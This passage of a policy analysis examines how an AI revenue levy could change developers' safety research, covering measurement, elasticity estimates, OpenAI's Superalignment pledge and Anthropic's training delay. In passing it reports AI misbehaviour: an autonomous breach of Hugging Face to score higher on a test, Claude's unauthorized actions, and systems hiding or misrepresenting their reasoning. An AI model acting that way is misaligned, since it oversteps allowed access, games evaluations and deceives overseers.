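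*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* also counts researchers at charities, universities and start-ups. It puts the number of people doing technical safety research at 604, measured in full-time jobs, while another version of the analysis puts it at 620, a difference of 2.6%. The count relies on teams that work on safety full time, so it leaves out engineers who do so part-time, and it may be too low for the largest developers. With an elasticity of 0.5, a levy would have to reduce expected revenue by more than 5% to change the number of researchers by 2.6%.

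### Papers and citations

The most consistent public record is a list of papers in the *AI Safety Index*. The list covers technical research that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm, either from people misusing AI systems or from systems pursuing the wrong goals. It includes work on understanding models' internal workings, supervising models and testing them for dangerous abilities. It excludes research on making models more capable, papers on hallucinations (a model's invented facts) and the documents that developers publish with each new model.

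| Developer | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Z.ai has at least ten safety staff but no papers on the list, because its team works on protecting products, while the list covers research on extreme risks. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, compiled the list up to July 2025, and the Future of Life Institute's staff then extended it. People can easily disagree about whether a paper would plausibly help prevent a disaster, so part of any change after that date may reflect the change in who compiled the list.

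Such small numbers also vary by chance. If a developer averages 20 papers a year and they appear at random, nearly a third of years will bring 15 or fewer, or 25 or more. If a levy reduced its research by 5%, it would publish one fewer paper a year. All nine developers together published 41 papers on the list in 2025. They would need to publish about 3,200 a year for a 5% fall from one year to the next to be statistically significant at the usual threshold.

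The zeros cause the same difficulty as with the hepatitis B vaccine, since a single paper from Mistral next year would be an infinite percentage increase. Economists sometimes avoid this by dividing the change by the average of the old and new figures, but the result can be meaningless. Filson and colleagues give the example of the flu vaccine, which Medicare decided in 1993 to pay for in full. If the vaccination rate rose from 50% to 57.5%, as they assume, and new trials went from zero to three a year, this method gives an elasticity of 14.33, the same as if companies had started 300 trials.

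Citations give more weight to work that other researchers use, but a paper from 2026 will have few for a year or two, and a famous developer's paper may attract them whatever its quality. Citation counts also exclude any method that a developer uses to make its models safer but does not publish.

Research can also move from formal papers to blogs. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had started a blog in December to share safety research in progress. A count of publications that excluded blog posts could fall even while the company was sharing more with outsiders.

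### Evaluations, safeguards and harm

Developers also publish evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do and how it behaves. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual review of the field, finds that tests of responsible behaviour are becoming more common but are not keeping up with AI's progress. Its co-chairs add in the introduction that leading developers are disclosing less and that independent tests do not always confirm developers' own results. Counting a developer's published evaluations does not show whether it has left out the most important ones.

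The methods that developers use should be more informative, because research protects people only if it is applied. OpenAI, for example, says it has an AI model check its internal coding agents' work for signs that they are acting against their users' intentions. But a list of safeguards does not show how well any of them work. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, Z.ai ticked all five listed preparations for an AI emergency, including a practice drill and a 24-hour duty roster. The institute's expert reviewers still gave the company an F for assessing risks and a D− overall. Z.ai may well have made all five preparations, but a study that only counted ticks would rank it among the safest developers.

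The public wants safety research to reduce harm, but that is the hardest result to measure. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports a related figure: Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service. Many of them may have harmed nobody, since the figure probably includes rival developers that used Anthropic's answers to train their own models. The estimate also depends on how hard the company looks for violations, so a safety project that improved detection could raise the figure.

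Catastrophes are so rare that counting them is a poor way to measure research meant to prevent them. If a project reduces the chance of a disaster from 2% a year to 1%, the most likely outcome over ten years is no disaster, with or without the project.

### Where does safety research end?

All these measures require someone to decide which work counts as safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, and that such models are also necessary to avoid disaster. If so, much of the work that makes a model safer also makes it sell better. A model that reliably follows instructions is less likely to delete a customer's files, but it is also a better product and may be more useful to a criminal.

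Tests for dangerous abilities also serve two purposes. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic's Mythos system found thousands of previously unknown software flaws and wrote programs to exploit them. Publishing that result warns the public and shows security companies what they could buy.

The choice of definition can reverse the apparent effect of a levy. Suppose a developer spends $40 million on research into the risks of future models, $110 million on red-teaming and filters against misuse, and $450 million on training its models with human feedback. In response to a levy, it cuts the research into future risks by $10 million and spends $50 million more on training that customers will pay for.

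| What counts as safety research | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research on future models only | $40 million | $30 million | −25% |
| The above, plus red-teaming and filters | $150 million | $140 million | −7% |
| The above, plus training with human feedback | $600 million | $640 million | +7% |

One way to measure research output is to count only work that the developer would not have funded for commercial reasons. In theory this isolates the research that the market undersupplies, but nobody outside the company can know what it would have funded, and its managers may not know either. Defining safety research by topic is easier to check, but it can include work that does little for safety and exclude work that matters. The *AI Safety Index*, for instance, excludes work on hallucinations, even though an invented drug dose could kill a patient. Defining it by team is simpler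 still, but a company can change what counts by quickly reorganising its teams.

The narrow definition seems best for studying a levy. It covers the work companies have the least commercial reason to protect, and counting that work together with training that improves the product would hide any loss. A study could still report the broader figures separately, since customers benefit from safer products.

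### What happens when AI writes the papers?

Mint reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's Claude models wrote 90% of the contributions to the company's code. In the third quarter its average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day as in 2024, which does not mean that each engineer became 45 times as useful. Paper counts may likewise grow faster than useful research, since AI can draft a paper, run extra experiments for it and turn one result into three manuscripts with very little effort.

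The *AI Safety Index* shows no such explosion yet. It lists 24 papers from the first five months of 2026, an annual rate of about 58, which is 40% more than in 2025. A selective list offers some protection because a person has to judge that each paper belongs on it. A raw count from a website where anyone can post a paper would probably rise much faster.

Such growth could easily hide the effect of a levy. Suppose a developer published 20 papers in the year before a levy, and better AI tools would have raised that to 40 the year after. If the levy reduces the number by 15%, the developer publishes 34, and comparing the two years shows a 70% increase.

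Some of the increase might be real, because AI can also do useful research. Anthropic expects AI systems to do much of the analysis behind its own risk assessments, according to the Future of Life Institute. As that happens, staff numbers will become a worse measure of safety research, and the computing power a developer gives it will become a better one. A company with 50 safety researchers and thousands of AI agents might do more safety research than one with 200 researchers and no spare computing power.

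### Designing a before-and-after study

A study of a levy would first need a fixed, written definition of safety research. Independent auditors could apply it to descriptions of individual projects without knowing whether each project began before or after the levy. Renaming a team would then not increase the amount of safety research credited to a developer.

The baseline year has to come before companies expect the levy, since they can respond before it starts, as drug companies did with Medicare's new coverage. Members of Congress introduced the main American AI tax bills in the summer of 2026, so 2025 may be the last year unaffected by expectations of a tax. Because the *AI Safety Index* changed counters in the middle of 2025, someone would have to recount that year's papers. An average of several earlier years would be safer than 2025 alone.

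The study also needs a comparison group of developers or types of research that the levy does not affect. If exempt developers' papers doubled from 20 to 40 while a taxed developer's rose from 20 to 34, the taxed developer would have published 15% fewer papers than if its output had also doubled. The comparison is between the changes in each group, so the groups do not need to start at the same level.

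A comparison group for AI will be hard to find. Several of the developers that a US tax might miss are foreign and have published little or no safety research by the index's definition. Researchers may also move between developers. If five leave a taxed developer for an exempt one, the difference between the two changes by ten, even though the total number of researchers stays the same. University researchers would be a more stable comparison group, unless the levy funded their work.

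Finally, the study should include an outcome that developers cannot easily relabel. Outside testers could spend a fixed number of hours on each new model, trying to make it help with a fixed set of dangerous tasks, and record how often they succeed. They would have to keep some tasks secret so that developers could not train models to pass the test. They should also repeat the attacks on a model from before the levy, because attack methods improve every year, which could otherwise look like a decline in safety research.

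## How much safety research could a levy cost?

No developer has yet paid a levy of this kind, so nobody can run such a study. A rough estimate is still possible if AI research responds to expected revenue about as strongly as drug research does. Filson and colleagues put the long-run elasticity for drugs between 0.25 and 1.5. The drug industry is among the donors to the centre that funded their review, according to the USC Schaeffer Center's *Analysis Finds Meaningful Impact on Pharmaceutical Innovation From Reduced Revenues*. Any resulting bias would presumably raise the estimates, since drug companies want lawmakers to believe that price cuts harm research.

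The hypothetical developer from the comparison of taxes earns $50 billion a year and spends $30 billion on research. Suppose a government charges it 3% of revenue, or $1.5 billion a year. The estimate assumes that:

- the levy is permanent, and the developer recovers none of it through higher prices;
- a 3% fall in expected revenue affects AI research as much as it would affect drug research;
- research spending falls by the same percentage as research output;
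- safety research gets 5% of the research budget, or $1.5 billion, before the levy.

The 5% is Gan's reference figure for computing power, and safety's share of the money could be quite different.

Research spending falls by 0.75% ($225 million) with an elasticity of 0.25, and by 4.5% ($1.35 billion) with an elasticity of 1.5. If safety keeps its 5% share of that spending, its funding falls by between $11 million and $68 million a year. The levy would therefore raise at least $22 for every dollar of safety research lost.

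### Total research and safety's share of it

Safety might not keep its share. Safety spending is the research budget multiplied by safety's share, so any change in it has two parts:

change in safety spending = (old share × change in research) + (new research × change in share).

Suppose the elasticity is 1.5 and the share falls from 5% to 4%. The first part is 5% of $1.35 billion, or $67.5 million. The second is 1% of the remaining $28.65 billion, or $286.5 million. Together they total $354 million, nearly a quarter of the safety budget. The table also shows what happens if the share rises.

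| Safety's share after the levy | Change in safety spending, elasticity 0.25 | Change in safety spending, elasticity 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | −$309 million | −$354 million |
| 5% | −$11 million | −$68 million |
| 6% | +$287 million | +$219 million |

Changing the share by one percentage point changes the result by nearly $300 million, while going from the lowest elasticity to the highest changes it by at most $68 million. The elasticity would have to be about 6.7, higher than any published drug estimate, for the fall in total research alone to reduce safety spending by a fifth.

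The estimate may be too low because AI costs more to supply than most drugs. Pills are usually cheap to make, so a drug company keeps most of its revenue after manufacturing. If the hypothetical developer spends its other $25 billion on serving customers, it has only $25 billion left before research, and the levy takes 6% of that. If research responds to this margin instead of revenue, every loss from lower research doubles. At a constant share, safety would lose $22 million to $135 million, which is still less than half the cost of a one-point slip.

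A developer that could not raise money elsewhere might take the whole $1.5 billion levy out of its research budget. If it cut all research equally, by 5%, safety research would lose $75 million. But the levy equals the entire safety budget, so a developer determined to protect its other research could pay it by closing its safety teams.

### Would developers cut safety first?

A manager who has to save money quickly will look for work that nobody will miss this year, which includes a lot of safety research. A developer may lose customers within months if it stops improving its models, but its sales carry on as before if it stops studying whether future models might deceive their operators.

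ARI's *AI Security Tax Incentive*, a proposal for a tax credit, argues that commercial pressure already favours rapid release over safety. One of its examples is OpenAI's GPT-4o, launched in 2024. The company reportedly rushed the safety tests to stay ahead of competitors, and an internal analysis after the launch found that the model exceeded OpenAI's own standard for harmful persuasion. However, OpenAI may not have been short of money in that case, only of time.

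Developers face outside pressure to do other safety work. Business customers might leave a developer whose models they couldn't control, and the cost of complying with state safety laws doesn't fall when revenue does. A developer that dropped its safeguards would also risk lawsuits, and an insurer might charge it more or refuse to cover it.

Amodei wants AI companies to remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, but doesn't think this is enough to ensure safety. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that liability "cannot do the job on its own". One reason is that a company can't pay more in damages than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit is weakest for the worst disasters. The blogger also suspects an unwilling developer could game a legal duty to write risk reports without much difficulty. Such a law might therefore do more to keep reports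 being written than to protect safety research.

Staff can also protect safety spending. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had persuaded them. He says those companies almost always became more interested in the practice. Amodei has an obvious stake in the story, but it is plausible while good researchers are scarce and can choose where they work.

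These pressures protect only part of the budget. Suppose customers and the law protect $600 million of the hypothetical developer's $1.5 billion. If the elasticity is 1.5 and safety's share falls to 4%, the $354 million loss would have to come from the other $900 million, a cut of 39%. That unprotected part probably includes most of the research on the dangers of future models, so a fall of one percentage point in safety's share would be more serious than it sounds.

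The likely direction of the effect depends partly on whether the levy leaves the developer short of cash. If the levy only lowers expected revenue, the developer has no direct reason to cut research that was never going to earn revenue. It might cut only its commercial research. If total research spending fell by 4.5% and safety spending stayed the same, safety's share would rise to about 5.2%.

A developer that ran out of cash would have to cut spending, and safety research would be easy to cut. The hypothetical developer could avoid this by selling about 0.3% of itself to raise $1.5 billion, since investors value it at $500 billion. A smaller developer that investors no longer wanted to fund might have to make the cuts.

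### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. In *Introducing Superalignment*, the company promised to devote "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. Less than a year later, it disbanded the team of about 25 people.

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people who knew the team's work. They said that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips, even though it never came close to using 20%. The team's allocation came from the company's regular computing budget, which OpenAI reviewed every quarter, rather than from a reserved supply. Managers routinely rejected its requests for more between reviews. The New Yorker later found that the team got only about 1% to 2% of the company's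 computing power, on the oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew.

For a developer with a $30 billion research budget, 20% would be $6 billion, while 1% to 2% would be $300 million to $600 million. The difference is at least fifteen times the largest loss in the table. However, the team never had the 20%, so the difference reflects a broken promise rather than a cut.

The promise was also vague. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it would get 20% every year, 5% a year, or very little until the fourth year. The promise also covered only the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. A developer whose computing power doubles every year could keep such a promise while safety's share shrank, because 5% of the original amount would be 2.5% of the total after one year and about 0.6% after three.

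A kinder interpretation is that the commitment covered safety work across the company, as OpenAI told US senators in 2024 it always had. The original announcement also said that many teams would contribute. After the team's leaders resigned, OpenAI moved the team's researchers into its wider research division. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, was open to the change but granted that critics had good reason to be sceptical. Safety researchers may have more influence if they work alongside the people building the models. But without a figure for the whole company, outsiders can't tell whether safety's overall share rose or fell.

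OpenAI's business was growing quickly, so a fall in revenue doesn't explain what happened. Chips were scarce, and the team seems to have competed for them with other parts of the company and lost. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, wrote after resigning that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

Office politics probably mattered too. The other leader, Ilya Sutskever, had voted to fire Sam Altman in November 2023 and lost influence when Altman returned. Most of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after that, although one said it had existed from the start.

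The departures of unhappy staff did not save the team. Fortune (2024) named eight more researchers who had left OpenAI by August 2024, including a cofounder, John Schulman. Researchers who threaten to leave may persuade a developer to spend more on safety, but if they leave, the developer has fewer people to do the work.

### Anthropic's training delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders.

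Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, so 100 people are nearly 2% of its staff. If 5% of staff worked on safety before the move, it would raise the share to about 7%, an increase twice as large as the drop in the table. The increase would be smaller under a narrow definition of safety research, because some of the 100 will work on security, such as preventing theft of the company's models.

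The delay had a cost. Amodei said that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that he also called the company's delays in launching models "costly". But Anthropic could easily afford them, having raised $81 billion in its stock market debut eleven days earlier. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. One day's trading proves little, though it gives no sign that investors punished the decision.

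Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, but it followed several months of incidents. In July, Altman said that a breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had forced OpenAI to pause its training. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the breach as part of an autonomous effort to score higher on a cybersecurity test. In September, Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams after Claude's actions. Each reassigned team had to meet security "exit criteria", which suggests that the company meant at least some of the moves to be temporary.

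A developer can reverse a voluntary increase in safety investment at any time. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic's earlier slowdowns were a good first step but that the industry needed predictable and verifiable ones. Landymore reports in *Anthropic Drops Its Huge Safety Pledge* that the company had dropped its best-known safety pledge in February 2026, with competitors "blazing ahead". In October, thezvi read Anthropic's share prospectus as saying that it would not slow down unless the whole industry did, but a month later the company delayed its training unilaterally.

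Anthropic thus weakened one safety commitment and strengthened others within ten months, while its revenue was growing extremely fast. Competition seems to have encouraged the weakening, and incidents and public attention the strengthening. Neither company was responding to a levy or a loss of sales, so the episodes don't show whether a levy would raise or lower safety's share. They do suggest that the share could realistically change by a percentage point or more in either direction. A small levy on a rich developer would probably affect the share less than the next serious incident or a rival's next release.

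### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

Drug companies and AI developers both invest in the hope of revenue that is uncertain and distant. Anthropic's prospectus lists AI-specific taxes among the risks to its business, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Investors can account for a possible levy before any government imposes one, much as drug companies responded to Medicare's new coverage before it began.

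The comparison is weaker for safety research. A drug company sells the drug that its research produces, so lower expected sales directly reduce the reward for that research. A study of whether next year's models might resist being switched off has no buyers. The drug elasticities are probably a better guide to capabilities research, and to safety work that customers pay for, than to research that mainly protects people who aren't customers.

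AI developers have also relied heavily on investors' money. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* reports that Anthropic had revenue of nearly $4.6 billion in 2025 and operating expenses of $12.65 billion, so sales covered little more than a third of its spending. A 3% levy would have cost about $138 million, or about 1% of those expenses. The damage could have been far greater if the levy had driven investors away. But sales are becoming more important. Computing cost Anthropic 201% of its revenue in the first half of 2025 and 55% a year later, according to The Indian Express.

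AI developers order much of their computing power years ahead, so they can't cut spending as quickly as a drug company, which can abandon a project between trials. The Wall Street Journal, quoted by thezvi, put Anthropic's cloud computing agreements at about $450 billion over seven to ten years, most of which Anthropic cannot cancel. A levy would not reduce that bill, so any quick savings would have to come from something else, such as staff. But if the levy led to higher prices and fewer customers, the developer would have spare computing power, already paid for, and could use some of it for safety research.

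A cut in drug prices can take decades to have its full effect on drug development, but AI developers release new models every few months and might make most of their adjustments to a levy within a year or two.

AI research may also be speeding up. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic's pace of development had roughly doubled, mostly because of help from AI. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company, but Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders can't check the figure.

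Fast growth makes the effect on total research look small. If a developer's research budget doubles every year, a 4.5% cut delays its growth by about 24 days. A fall in safety's share of the budget from 5% to 4% delays growth in safety spending by almost four months.

Finally, less AI research might make the public safer, whereas less drug research is generally bad for patients. With an elasticity of 1.5 and a constant safety share, the levy removes $68 million of safety research and $1.28 billion of other research, much of it on capabilities. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that developers should improve capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* also treats slower development as a way to reduce existential risk. If they are right, a levy could reduce both safety research and danger. But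 24 days is not much extra time, and an exempt rival could use it to catch up.

Even that benefit disappears if the developer protects its capability research by cutting safety research. With an elasticity of 0.25 and a safety share of 4%, total research falls by $225 million and safety research by $309 million, so the developer spends $84 million more on other research than it did before the levy.

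## What changes when safety research is published openly?

Because drug companies have an exclusive right to sell what they invent, they can warn that price controls will mean fewer new medicines for patients. A patent makes an invention public but stops anyone else from selling it, and members of the World Trade Organization must grant at least 20 years of protection. Most pills are cheap to copy, so without that right a company would struggle to recover its research costs. *Pharmaceutical Regulation and Incentives for Innovation in an International Perspective* (Dubois, 2025) cites evidence that companies are unlikely to launch a drug in a country where it has no patent, and estimates that 1% more expected revenue brings roughly 0.6% to 0.7% more new drugs.

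A developer that publishes a safety method gains much less from it, because rivals can start using the method at once. The developer may still sell a somewhat safer model, but so will its rivals. Sales therefore repay only a small part of published safety research, so a tax on sales reduces the return on that research by less. How much this protects the research depends on what the developer gains from publishing besides sales.

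### Why do developers publish?

Businesses commonly publish research. In *Do firms publish?*, Camerani, Rotolo and Grassano (2018) found that 84% of the firms they studied, across 20 industrial sectors, had contributed to at least one publication between 2011 and 2015. In *Why do firms publish?*, Rotolo, Camerani and colleagues (2022) reviewed 164 studies and found five motives: gaining access to outside knowledge, attracting and keeping researchers, supporting patents and other intellectual property, building reputation, and helping to sell products.

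Recruitment is probably the most reliable of these motives for AI developers. Researchers build careers on published work, and *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) lists recruiting and fundraising among the reasons that corporate labs publish. This evidence is indirect, though, and doesn't measure how much more a developer would have to pay safety researchers who could never publish.

Reputation can encourage either openness or secrecy. *On closed-door AI safety research*, an online essay based partly on conversations with current and former staff, points out that a developer gains from being "the only safe lab", and publishing its methods would end that advantage. It cites interviews by Sandhaus and colleagues (2025) with people in the self-driving car industry, who regarded safety knowledge as a competitive edge and were reluctant to share crash data. A developer might also hide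 a safety method that it considers too expensive to use, because people could ask why its own models lacked it.

So far, regulators have mostly obtained documents rather than safety methods. New York and California require developers to have safety plans, but the plans need not explain a technique in enough detail for a rival to copy it. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* finds that leading developers rarely test a model both with and without its safeguards, and that the results they report are often too vague to inform policy. The prospect of stricter rules could even encourage developers to keep their safety methods secret, because the first one able to comply would win customers while its rivals caught up.

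The remaining motive for publishing is to lower the risk that developers share. In an older post on cooperation between developers, OpenAI observed that the whole airline industry benefits commercially from strict attention to safety. Besides the harm itself, one AI developer's disaster could likewise bring public anger and harsh regulation on all of them. According to the closed-door essay, a senior member of Anthropic's technical staff said in 2023 that the company's policy was to publish safety research even when this hurt it commercially, although it didn't publish everything.

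Joint testing is better evidence than a stated policy. In August 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI published the results of safety tests on each other's models. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*, both companies switched off some external safeguards for the tests, which looked for flattery, self-preservation and willingness to help with misuse. Anthropic judged two of OpenAI's reasoning models to be at least as well aligned as its own but found worrying behaviour in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude 4 models did less well when testers tried to bypass the models' built-in safeguards.

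Anthropic and OpenAI each let a direct competitor publish criticism of its products, which is hard to explain by an interest in sales alone. But the tests covered models that were already public, and both companies had released newer ones by the time the results appeared. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* reports that Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's special access soon after the tests in a dispute over terms of use, which both companies said was unrelated.

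### How a revenue tax affects published research

A developer that keeps its results secret spends on research until the last dollar brings in exactly one dollar after tax, or (1 − t)b′(s) = 1. Publishing changes this in two ways. A share β of the revenue benefit leaks to rivals, and the developer gains something that the tax doesn't touch, r(s), such as researchers who accept lower pay in return for the freedom to publish. The rule becomes

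(1 − t)(1 − β)b′(s) + r′(s) = 1.

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that b(s) = 20√s, with all amounts in millions of dollars. Suppose also that half the revenue benefit leaks, so β = 0.5, and that r(s) = 10√s. Then b′(s) = 10/√s and r′(s) = 5/√s, which gives

√s = 5(1 − t) + 5.

Without a tax, √s is 10 and the developer spends $100 million. A 10% revenue tax lowers √s to 9.5 and spending to about $90 million, compared with $81 million when the developer publishes nothing. These numbers only illustrate the mechanism and were chosen so that both cases start at $100 million. A real developer's β and r(s) could be very different.

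| $ million spent on research | No tax | 10% revenue tax | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results kept secret | 100 | 81 | −19% |
| Results published, no other benefit | 25 | 20 | −19% |
| Results published, untaxed benefit | 100 | 90 | −10% |
| Results published, half of that benefit taxed | 100 | 86 | −14% |

In the second row, half the revenue leaks and the developer gets nothing in return. The developer does far less research even before the tax, and the tax still cuts that research by 19%. Research is less sensitive to the tax only when part of its reward is untaxed, so leakage alone doesn't protect it.

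The motive for publishing therefore matters. Lower wages and a smaller chance of disaster don't count as revenue. Sales to customers attracted by a reputation for safety do, and so do government contracts won through a good reputation with regulators. The last row assumes that half the benefit of publishing eventually becomes taxable sales.

A revenue tax also makes publishing slightly more attractive. Without a tax, the developer in the example gains $100 million after research costs whether it publishes or not. With the tax, it gains about $90 million if it publishes and $81 million if it keeps its results secret. At the 3% rate in several American proposals, the difference is only about $3 million, which would rarely outweigh the value of a real commercial secret.

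A profit tax with full deduction of costs could increase published research. Suppose the untaxed benefit is something the developer's leaders value for its own sake, such as a lower risk of catastrophe. An 18% profit tax then raises spending from $100 million to about $123 million, because the government bears 18% of the cost but doesn't tax the benefit. If the benefit is instead lower wages, spending stays at $100 million, because lower wages increase taxable profit.

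A firm that is short of cash may still cut published research. The rule assumes that a developer can fund any project worth more than it costs, but goodwill among researchers doesn't provide cash for current bills.

### What developers publish and what they keep back

Developers publish a good deal of research on training models to behave well and on testing them before release. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared five leading companies with leading universities, using 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, and found that corporate research was concentrated on this training and testing, with less on what happens once people are using the models.

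*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) notes that developers can publish research on models' internal workings with few worries, but that some research on resisting attacks is safer unpublished because attackers could learn from it. For example, a developer that discovers how to make a widely used model explain weapon-making has a good reason not to publish the method.

Developers can share such findings privately instead of publishing them. The closed-door essay describes a March 2025 agreement in which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft committed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The public description of the agreement doesn't mention sharing methods for fixing them, and it is unclear how binding the commitment is.

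Other restrictions are commercial. The essay cites an April 2025 Financial Times report that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Former researchers said the company had become especially wary of papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look worse than rivals. People who have worked at OpenAI give conflicting accounts of what it publishes. Calvin French-Owen, a former employee, wrote in July 2025 that the company didn't publish most of its safety work. Leo Gao, a researcher at the company, said that it did publish most of its work relevant to existential risk. Steven Adler, another former employee, recalled resistance to publishing work that drew attention to such risks. Gao and Adler could both be right about their own projects.

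OpenAI also seems to have grown more cautious about unwelcome findings outside safety. In *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth*, Landymore relays a 2025 Wired report that at least two members of its economic research team had left because they thought the company was reluctant to publish bad news about AI's effect on the economy. The company's chief strategy officer then told staff that it should "build solutions" as well as publish research on hard subjects.

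By autumn 2026 the debate had shifted to what outsiders may publish. Anthropic's Amodei had said that external evaluators should be able to publish key findings without the developer's editorial control, and OpenAI had said something similar. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public* reported that in early October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators published because they feared losing trade secrets. Anthropic replied that evaluators it already worked with decided what to publish, while it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information.

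Readers may need a trade secret to judge the danger. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety nonprofits, wrote a report on the Hugging Face breach, and OpenAI removed nonpublic information from it. The two groups stood by their conclusions and said that nothing else important to those conclusions was missing. They also admitted that fear of discouraging developers from inviting evaluators in future had influenced what they wrote and redacted.

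If a developer never publishes a method, both the leak and the benefit of publishing shrink, so the tax cuts research by closer to the 19% in the table's first row. An embargo has a smaller effect. If a six-month delay reduces the leak from 50% to 20% and researchers still value publishing late, the 10% tax cuts research by about 12% instead of 10%. The leak is probably never zero, since a former OpenAI employee told the essay's author that breakthroughs tend to spread informally anyway.

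### When one developer cuts back

When a developer publishes its safety research, a tax reduces that research by a smaller percentage, but the loss affects more developers. Suppose a developer produces ten safety methods a year, and that number falls in proportion to its safety spending. If five developers use each published method, there are 50 uses in all, and the 10% tax eliminates one method and therefore five uses. If the developer keeps its methods secret, the same tax eliminates about two methods but only two uses, because no other developer had them.

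Publishing is still much better for the public, since 45 uses remain when the research is published and eight when it isn't. But a study that covered only the taxed developer would miss four fifths of the loss from published work. Even developers exempt from the levy would lose something.

The example assumes that rivals use what they read. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. Where developers already ignore good published methods, losing another one does little harm, and stronger reasons to adopt existing methods would achieve more than publishing a new one.

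Gan's race model suggests how sharing safety research might affect risk. In its main scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If each month of safety research produced a quarter more knowledge, perhaps because developers shared more of it, the chance would fall to 63% as long as they didn't race faster. In the model they do, so it falls only to 66%. Getting a quarter less knowledge from each month of research has a larger effect. The chance rises to 89%, because the developers move nearly all their computing power into capability research.

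Publishing capability research works differently from publishing safety research. Gan considers an ideal case in which every developer publishes its capability findings immediately. No developer can then get ahead, so they all slow to the pace they would have chosen together. Actual publication falls well short of this ideal, because companies delay releases, keep some findings to themselves and can't stop foreign rivals from reading the rest.

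Some research, such as training on human feedback, improves both safety and commercial value. Blomquist and colleagues warn that this gives developers and governments a reason not to share it. If a levy led to fewer such papers being published, rivals would lose both benefits.

If a developer keeps its safety research secret, cutting that research mainly harms its own models, but outsiders can hardly detect the cut. Drug research offers some evidence on how much others depend on open results. Dubois cites a study which found that human genes covered by the company Celera's intellectual property attracted 20% to 30% less research and product development than genes in the public domain, and that the gap closed once the restrictions ended. A later study found that gene patents on average did not seem to hold back research, so the harm from restricting knowledge probably varies a lot from case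 to case.

### Can universities and public institutes fill the gap?

Outsiders can replace some published safety research because they can read the earlier papers, see which questions remain open and test ideas on models that anyone can download. Public money might also encourage developers to do more research. Dubois reports that an extra $10 million from the National Institutes of Health led to about 2.3 more patents on average, without displacing private research. In another study, public spending on basic research stimulated considerably more private research in the long run.

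The drug results may overstate how much published safety research would encourage developers to invest in their own. A drug company that builds on a university's discovery can patent the medicine and sell it exclusively, so public research increases the return on the company's own research. A developer that builds on a published safety method gets no such right, so it might use the method and spend less on its own safety research.

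Universities also can't replace work that needs a model they aren't allowed to use. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, relaying an Axios report of November 2026, describes unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic as far more capable than the public ones. It also says that some advanced systems hide their reasoning or explain it misleadingly. Universities can study this behaviour in weaker models, but they can't check whether their findings hold for systems that only the developer can run.

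*Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (2025) proposes, as a partial solution, requiring each developer to release a small model derived from its large one. Outsiders could use the small model to develop safeguards, which the developer could then apply to the large one. According to the paper, this would require one extra training run. The approach depends on the small model failing in the same ways as the large one, which seems least likely for dangers that appear only at high levels of capability.

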